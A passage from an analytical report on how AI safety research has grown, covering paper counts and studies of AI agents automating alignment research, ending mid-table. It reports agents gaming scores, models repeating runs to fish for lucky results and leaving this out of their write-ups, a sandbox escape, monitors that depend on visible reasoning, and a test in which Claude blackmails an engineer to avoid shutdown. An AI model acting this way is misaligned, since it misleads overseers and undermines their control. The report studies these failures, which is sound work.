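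That is more than four times the 85 FTEs McAleese gave the first three companies six months earlier. The companies can't have hired that fast, so most of the gap must come from different definitions. Olson's method isn't public, and a "safety" job at an AI company could mean alignment research, policy or removing abusive content. A funder can't tell from either number whether alignment has enough people.

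### The rise in conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (July 2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes, including AI safety, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
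| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2022 share of papers, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

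Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same curve in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share was 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% (1,282 papers) in 2025. Silva screened for candidates, then dropped about 30% of them because safety was only a minor topic. Both classifications used DeepSeek models that read only titles and abstracts, so they could share some mistakes. But when Silva rescreened a sample with another company's model, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research in 98% of cases.

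The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, which is far faster than fellowships could have trained new people. Most of the extra papers probably came from machine-learning researchers who changed topic. A similar pattern holds for computer science generally. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, split the growth in papers into two parts:

papers = number of authors × papers per author

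One study divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors and found that nearly all the growth in papers from 2010 to 2025 came from having more authors. This remained true after ChatGPT came out, although AI tools had made writing faster. The study didn't examine safety separately, but if safety is similar, its extra papers required many more people.

The supply of people who can run experiments therefore seems to grow quickly when a subject becomes attractive, at least among those who already know machine learning. It is less clear that the supply of people who can choose good alignment problems has grown as fast.

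### Why papers per researcher would mislead

Dividing the number of conference papers by McAleese's headcount gives 0.16 papers per FTE in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that researchers became nearly eight times as productive and that alignment avoided the diminishing returns found in other fields.

The two numbers cover mostly different people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the full texts of 954 of the safety papers from 2026 for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in only 150 of them (16%), compared with about a third of the earlier papers. The search missed perhaps 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change the result. Some of the 150 papers are linked only by a grant, and a university group funded this way may not appear in McAleese's count.

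Much of what the safety organisations produce is also missing from the conferences. McAleese lists 100 FTEs at three organisations that mainly test models (UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research). A lot of their work appears in reports and blog posts, which the classification leaves out along with workshop papers and preprints. If an organisation spent more time one year testing unreleased models and less time writing papers, its productivity would appear to fall.

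Counting authors instead of FTEs has the opposite problem and can overstate the field's size. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers had 20,690 authors. Of these, 9,634 had written only about safety, which is 16 times McAleese's technical headcount. But 78% of all authors appeared on just one paper. Some had only recently arrived and will write more, while others may have spent a few weeks on a safety project and moved on.

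A fair measure of productivity would track the same people's time and output, and would give some credit for work that never becomes a paper.

### What the papers are about

Both classifications assign each safety paper to one main topic.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
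| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 |
| Control (getting safe work from a model that may be scheming) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 3 |
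| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers, including topics not listed | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The columns overlap, but they cover different years and conferences and use different rules for borderline papers. Even so, interpretability has the largest share in both, and control's share is close to zero. Silva calculates that control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together make up 1.3% of safety papers. These topics cover the dangers that people in the field most often give as their reason for working on it.

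Counting conference papers exaggerates the gap. McAleese lists 11 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations that specialise in control, and they have certainly produced more than a paper or so a year. Researchers who test a company's unreleased model for dangerous abilities are also more likely to write a report than a conference paper. But unpublished work is unlikely to make control anywhere near as large as interpretability.

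A shortage of compute doesn't explain the pattern well. Agent foundations needs almost no compute, yet it accounts for only 1% to 2% of the papers. Interpretability and red-teaming can use a lot, but a university group can also do them on a small model with published weights. In all the popular topics, a researcher can run an experiment and report a score within a few months, as Wentworth's account of the field would predict. According to Silva, 94% of safety papers use automated metrics.

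Silva's own concern is that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Part of this gap follows from Silva's definitions, which classify most work on social bias as ethics. But some of the harm comes from safety methods themselves. Several papers presented and published as ethics research found that toxicity filters and alignment training treated speakers of African American English worse. Someone who builds such filters and reads only the safety literature could easily miss these findings.

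### What the companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of published research that three companies devote to safety. A language model classified 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index by title alone. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

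The companies' ranges of uncertainty overlapped or nearly did because there were so few publications. The fall at Anthropic may also be an artefact, because the study left out a separate alignment blog where the company publishes much of its safety work. Readers found well over a dozen missing posts there.

The main difficulty, which better data wouldn't remove, is that companies keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret but are often willing to publish safety work. Safety's share of their publications will therefore usually be higher than its share of their research. DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which lowers safety's share of its publications but is unrelated to its work on language models. Anthropic's disclosure that about 6% of one week's research compute went to safety is a better guide than any count of its blog posts.

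### Separate communities and a few connecting people

Counts of papers don't show whether newcomers collaborate outside their own group. To study this in safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller linked people who had written a paper together. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and labelled each as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their work.

In this network, 83% of collaborations were between people with the same label, and the figure for safety researchers was 74%. The safety and ethics communities were also less connected than chance would predict. A chain of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

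They also argue that the links between safety and ethics depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure is still 53% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the network as a whole, in which a few people write papers with many others. The divide between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points.

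The study measures routes between two fields, and a person can be well connected without having the best ideas, so it doesn't show that alignment research itself would stop without those 46 people. Still, most authors in the network appear once and a few connect everyone else, which fits what employers told MATS about the shortage of senior researchers. New authors arrive quickly, but it takes years for one to become someone through whom groups learn about each other's work.

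### Whether more papers meant more progress

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that the field should concentrate on better and more relevant research, instead of only adding papers and researchers. That may be good advice, but the study's data can't support it, because they include no scores for the papers' quality or impact. Rating each paper's relevance to existential risk was considered but rejected, because language models were poor at the task and people's own ratings sometimes contradicted each other.

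Acceptance at a leading conference is a weak sign of quality. The three conferences accepted a fairly steady 20% to 30% of submissions throughout, so the growth in safety papers didn't come from reviewers accepting nearly everything. But reviewers judge whether a paper is new and sound by the standards of machine learning, and a paper can meet those standards without making any model safer. Silva reports that papers became more committed to safety as their number grew, which is some evidence that authors weren't simply adding a fashionable word to unrelated work.

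The papers seldom test their methods in use. Only 0.8% of safety papers draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit one, compared with close to 5% of ethics papers for each. This is partly because academics rarely have access to a company's training process. With so little testing, the literature can grow for years without showing which of its methods a developer could rely on. Wen and colleagues made a rare attempt to find out with a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, but the results were disappointing.

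Leike reported better audit scores for Anthropic's models, which is some evidence of progress inside the companies. He did not say how much of this came from published research, and the improvement could have happened with far fewer than 744 papers. The sandbox escape at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that capable models still do serious things their developers don't want. It doesn't prove that alignment research has failed, since weaker models couldn't have done it.

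None of the studies of the field's growth checks whether its results replicate, whether developers have adopted its methods, or whether experts think the average paper has become better or worse. Even a sharp fall in average quality wouldn't show that growth had failed. If 20% of the papers from 2022 and only 5% of those from 2025 were useful to someone trying to make a frontier model safe, the number of useful papers would still have risen from about 10 to 37. That is slightly less than a fourfold rise in useful papers from a fifteenfold rise in all papers, which is roughly what a λ of 0.5 predicts if the number of researchers grew as fast as the number of papers. A funder could reasonably be disappointed by that return and still want more researchers.

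Measuring the real percentages would not be expensive. The list of papers is public, so a funder could take all 48 from 2022 and a random 100 from 2025. It could pay independent teams to repeat the main experiments and ask engineers at the AI companies which of the methods they use. If the engineers used methods from 10 of the 100, the true share for all 2025 papers would probably lie between 6% and 17%. Reviewers could also read the papers without knowing their dates and say which they would have funded. They would disagree about conceptual work, as experts in the field usually do, but the replications and the engineers' answers would show how much of the experimental work replicates and gets used.

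## What AI agents have achieved on alignment problems that can be scored

Reviewers and engineers take a long time to judge a year's worth of alignment papers, but for some problems a program can score a new method within hours. Wen and colleagues call these problems outcome-gradable. They suit AI agents because an agent can try an idea, see the score and try again without waiting for a person. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies of agents doing this. These studies are the most direct evidence so far of what happens to alignment research when labour becomes cheap.

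### Weak-to-strong supervision and its score

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, which uses small models to study how people might supervise smarter systems. The weak model, or teacher, labels examples, many of them wrongly, and the strong model, or student, learns from those labels. At worst the student copies the teacher's mistakes, but it can also use what it already knows to do better than the teacher. In the main experiment, the models had to decide which of two chatbot replies was better.

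The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group that has also worked on the problem, credits to Burns and colleagues:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of another copy of the strong model, trained on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that drops to 58% has a PGR of −0.1. A PGR near one means the student did almost as well as it would have with correct labels, though in this example it would still be wrong about a fifth of the time.

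Researchers need the correct labels to calculate the ceiling. Wen and colleagues had these labels and hid them from the agents. Nobody would have correct labels for a system that outperformed every human expert, so weak-to-strong supervision can be scored by outcome only in small-scale versions like this one.

### Two people and nine agents

Two researchers on the study spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including the experiments. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results, code storage, and access to a server that returned scores. The agents received no instructions beyond a vague starting direction.

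Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student itself grouped similar examples, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues understood and checked these methods in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them.

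The comparison between people and agents is uneven. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones, so 0.23 measures the earlier literature more than what two people could discover in a week. The agents could also build on the researchers' code. They could check their scores as often as they liked, so they could choose whatever did best on the test data, including methods that were partly lucky.

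Comparing by money is fairer than comparing by hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues pay human researchers, $18,000 would have kept the two people working for another seven and a half days, with nothing left over for compute. With that time and freedom to try new ideas, they might well have got far past 0.23, but it seems less likely that they would have closed nearly the whole gap.

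Anthropic also chose a favourable problem. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success, and adds that most alignment problems are less neat.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

To check whether the high scores came from quirks of one dataset, the team tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

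These results are better evidence of real progress than the score of 0.97, because the agents had not spent five days improving their scores on these datasets. They also show that a method can depend on an ability the model has in one subject but not in another.

The test on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, went worse, with a gain of half a point that was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect had vanished in production and that Anthropic had tested the agents' best method. In its summary, Anthropic also calls this method the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production.

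The method corrects the teacher's labels by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. It plausibly failed because the team asked Sonnet 4 only for a one-word choice between reply A and reply B, and the preferences this produced were too weak to correct much. Letting the model reason before choosing might have helped, but the team didn't try it. The failure shows that someone still has to do the work of making small-model results carry over, though one attempt with one method can't show that they generally don't. In a production system, that work includes checking that a method runs efficiently and fits the existing software, which PGR doesn't measure.

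### Ten alignment failures

For the August study, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour that a released model might plausibly show, whereas weak-to-strong supervision is a research problem most users of AI will never notice. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, using small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the safety gap closed |
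|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it has shown it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
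| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The safety gap is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For each failure, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, which makes it hard to do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero.

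Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, so that it couldn't invent a better rationale after seeing the result. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model or trained on test data. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every automated audit with a tool called Petri.

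The fixes may have weakened the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each of these tests had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before the check would reliably catch it. In the version on Anthropic's research blog, Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company would want to know whether drops of that size were real before using the methods in a product.

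### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, the team collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and the team then ran the experiment.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average. These figures compare the best results of long searches with typical human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the best human proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

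The people also never saw how their ideas scored. Under this scoring rule, a good idea with one fixable fault can score zero, and only the agents could find the fault and submit again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they point out that taking the best of about 150 scored methods inflates the agents' result.

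The best human idea and the best agent method for the deception problem were similar. Both trained the model on the answers it gave when asked neutrally, so that it would give the same answers under pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. The agents' advantage seems to have come mostly from being able to test and refine an idea many times.

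The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and at low cost. If all five worked throughout, they used 32 agent-hours, or about $130 at the study's figure of $4 an hour. Five chips at $3 an hour would add about $100. A single human idea could cost up to $1,200 in wages before anyone had run an experiment.

### Work on larger models

Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training, which the released Opus 4.8 went through, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 could create only training data, not new training methods, and its best dataset had about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public sources. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

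Both comparisons favor the agent, because Sonnet 5 chose its winner with the same audit that produced the 65% figure, and Anthropic's normal training has to cover far more than ten failures. Even so, on problems Anthropic had already learned to measure, a weaker model got most of the way to a good result on a near-frontier model in two and a half days.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the later version of the study, describes two further experiments. Twelve agents spent a week on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100 chips, so each experiment used about 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost between $24,000 and $48,000 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed. The agents would cost about $8,000 per experiment at $4 an hour each. In the small-model experiments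 an agent cost about as much as its chip, but here the chips cost three to six times as much as the agents. When agents supply the labour, the share of the budget spent on compute for experiments therefore depends on the size of the model.

Much of that compute produced no improvement. The agents found the best acceptable method for the 72-billion-parameter model about 80 hours before the end, and none of their 112 later attempts beat it.

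### Agents that converge on the same ideas

When many agents work at once, they tend to settle on the same few ideas, and the two studies' findings differ on how much this matters.

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave the agents in one team different starting points and let the agents in another choose their own. The team with assigned starting points did better. These starting points were deliberately vague. For example, one agent was told to use interpretability tools, and another to change how much weight each training example received. The undirected agents concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached a PGR a little below 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

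More detailed guidance made things worse. When the researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was full of self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible did not work. A fixed sequence of steps also held agents back, because they could no longer test an idea with a quick, small experiment before committing to a full one. These findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale, and the main comparison had only one team on each side.

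The agents' proposals converged just as much in the August study. On sycophancy, 98% used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But different starting points didn't help this time. Chen and colleagues got similar results from 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

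*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also tested variety within teams directly, on jailbreaks. Some teams got five different human ideas, some got one idea to share and some got none, with seven runs of each kind. The paper measures variety with Shannon entropy, which can be converted into the number of families of methods a team effectively used.

| Jailbreak teams | Families in use at the start | Families in use in the second half |
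|---|---|---|
| Five different human ideas | 3.7 | about 1.3 |
| One shared human idea | 2.8 | about 1.3 |
| No human idea | not given | about 1.3 |

The extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Both results could be right, because the problems were different. The best published method for weak-to-strong supervision had recovered only 0.23 of the gap, so the agents had good reason to try ideas far from the existing literature. For jailbreaks, the literature already contained methods that worked, and the agents read a survey of it before they started, so an agent probably lost little by dropping its own idea for a popular one. The August agents also saw a ranking of every method, with its code, before each new attempt, which encouraged them to copy the top-ranked one.

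There is a hint that copying the leader also has benefits. On sycophancy, agents that could no longer see each other's results closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, but that comparison used single runs, and repeated runs differed by more than that. The agents could also make large gains inside one family of methods. With only plain supervised training, they closed at most 6% of the sycophancy gap. When they could combine techniques, they reached 26%, mainly by finding better ways for the model to learn from its own answers.

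Demanding originality gave mixed results. In two extra runs, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge found surprising, and the scores were as good as before or better. In the separate Petri audits, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the one for sycophancy was worse.

Giving the agents in a large team different starting points is worth trying because it adds almost nothing to the cost. It is most likely to help on problems for which no published method works well. Where a good method exists, nine agents may do little more than refine it, and the ninth will add much less than the first.

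### Gaming the score

Some agents in both studies tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues tried hard to prevent this, but they predicted none of the agents' tricks, and closing one loophole led to new ones. They disqualified the attempts they caught. In the August study, a monitor found such attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. None became a reported result, though one reached the top three for its failure.

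A rate of 2.4% is more serious in a search than in ordinary work. A team that tries 150 methods would make three or four such attempts, and because the search keeps whatever scores highest, one that succeeded unnoticed could be chosen as the best method. The monitor also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

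Agents can't yet take over this checking completely. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a benchmark for locating this kind of cheating and finds that current research agents aren't good enough at it. People therefore still have to inspect the methods that matter and test them on data that no agent has been able to use.

### From running experiments to designing evaluations

The two studies show that AI agents can ease one part of the shortage of researchers. When a problem has a trustworthy score, a laboratory can now pay a few dollars an hour for agents to propose a method, code it, run it and improve it. OpenAI similarly reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

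Because that labour is so cheap, Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues describe a workflow in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones.

The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments in which the evaluation was poor. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes one in an appendix. Agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several, and they closed 71% of the gap on it. Their winning method was then tested on two benchmarks they hadn't seen. It closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked with a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over.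 More agents or more chips would only have raised the scores on those benchmarks further.

An evaluation can also leave out something that people care about. In the week-long experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, one method scored 48.0, but the team rejected it because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. Most of the other rejections had the same cause. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. If the team had judged by score alone, it would have picked a less helpful model.

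Even with several good benchmarks, extra effort may stop making models safer. When the team audited methods from different points in the deception ranking, one from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, on a scale where lower is safer and the untrained model scored 7.5. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Perhaps the benchmarks couldn't guide further improvement, or perhaps such small models couldn't become much safer in half an hour of training. With only four methods audited for each failure, the researchers couldn't tell which. If the benchmarks were the limit, half of each search improved the benchmark score but hardly improved safety.

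Good evaluations take human time, most of which these studies did not have to pay for. Other researchers had built the public benchmarks over several years. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They used four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, which makes 2,000 to 3,000 items. If each item took two minutes, which is a guess, the reading alone would cost $10,000 to $15,000 at $150 an hour. The agents' work in the ten main searches cost at most about $9,600 at $4 an hour. Choosing what to measure may well have cost more than searching for the methods.

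People seem to contribute more to creating benchmarks than to searching for fixes. Human ideas for fixing failures didn't improve the agents' results, but *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people who direct agents in creating benchmarks still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Some of what alignment researchers need to judge has no usable score, which is why Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks. For failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark, Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which failures a new system will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a test.

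Better evaluations may need many more chips. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, while the August methods trained for half an hour and faced mostly short tests. Trying 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours. If each method needed two days on the same chip, the search would take 7,200 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues want to train a model to predict which methods are worth such a long test, because otherwise alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. A laboratory that solved its shortage of good evaluations by running longer tests could run short of compute again.

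## Whether automation carries over to open-ended research

In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose the problems and built the tests before the agents started. Two other groups gave agents less help in 2026. Epoch AI gave its agents a score but asked them to invent a training method that people had found only through a research project. A group based mainly at Princeton University gave its agents only a research question.

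### Inventing a new training method

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $4,500 to $9,000 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed. The agents had to think of ideas, program them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

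Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after equal training time and left out the part that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average run. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out. A person therefore has to check everything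 such an agent reports, which takes up some of the research time the agent was supposed to save.

Newer models did better, but SDPO was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Having the right idea was evidently not enough, as Wen and colleagues had warned.

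SDPO is a demanding standard, because people publish the ideas that worked. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either, and one invention is a small sample. Still, these agents achieved far less than Wen and colleagues' agents, though both had a score to improve. Weak-to-strong supervision probably had more easy gains left, because earlier methods had worked poorly. A score seems to help most on problems that few people have worked on, and alignment has many such problems.

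### Answering a question without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked an agent to write a paper on each that would be good enough for the same conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the questions, reviewed the results.

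One of the questions, which is close to alignment, was about how well people can control the "personas" of language models, meaning the characters a model can take on. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has been given unfamiliar data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate allowance of GPU time.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

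The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when it failed. They repeated this until only their weakest ideas were left. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none helped, concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

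Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both lacked judgement about how to use their model budget and finished with more than half of it unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped them.

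The persona agent did find that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave badly in other situations, a result its reviewer thought might be interesting. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, the agents usually dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, perhaps because these agents had no score to raise.

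Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. No person attempted either question in six days, so the low scores don't show that a researcher with the same time would have done better. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all of the faults reappeared.

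Both tests used models that companies have since replaced. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried newer ones on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This suggests that agents still struggle with work that people judge by more than a score, although the tasks didn't test alignment research.

### Why mathematics has gone better

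AI has done much better on famous open problems in mathematics. In 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a function is built from polynomials and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. Finding a counterexample is very hard, but checking one only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

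Progress has been so fast that surveys of it go out of date within months. In August, METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no acceleration in research on the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Humans had proved every improvement until then. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2", reports that the value has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

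Mathematicians had stated these problems precisely, in some cases more than a century earlier. A program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. A failed attempt wastes some compute but misleads nobody. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such program, and nobody has one for deciding whether an alignment method will still work on the next model.

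Mathematical alignment research should therefore benefit directly from these advances. If someone can state a claim about debate or another oversight method as a theorem, an AI system may be able to prove it. A person still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real model, because a proof checker can't.

But easy checking doesn't guarantee faster progress. METR's August note compared the rate of public discoveries in several fields before and during 2026. Reports of software flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics sped up somewhat. Seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, such as competitions to train a small model as quickly as possible, also have exact scores, but METR found no clear acceleration in them. It suggests that people may have spent less money on those problems, that they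 may be harder for AI, or that companies may be keeping improvements secret.

### When a better score isn't better alignment

A model that passes an alignment test may still misbehave elsewhere, whereas a proved theorem remains true wherever people use it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues examined this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their test put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on several kinds of data. Dataset sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

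| Extra training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
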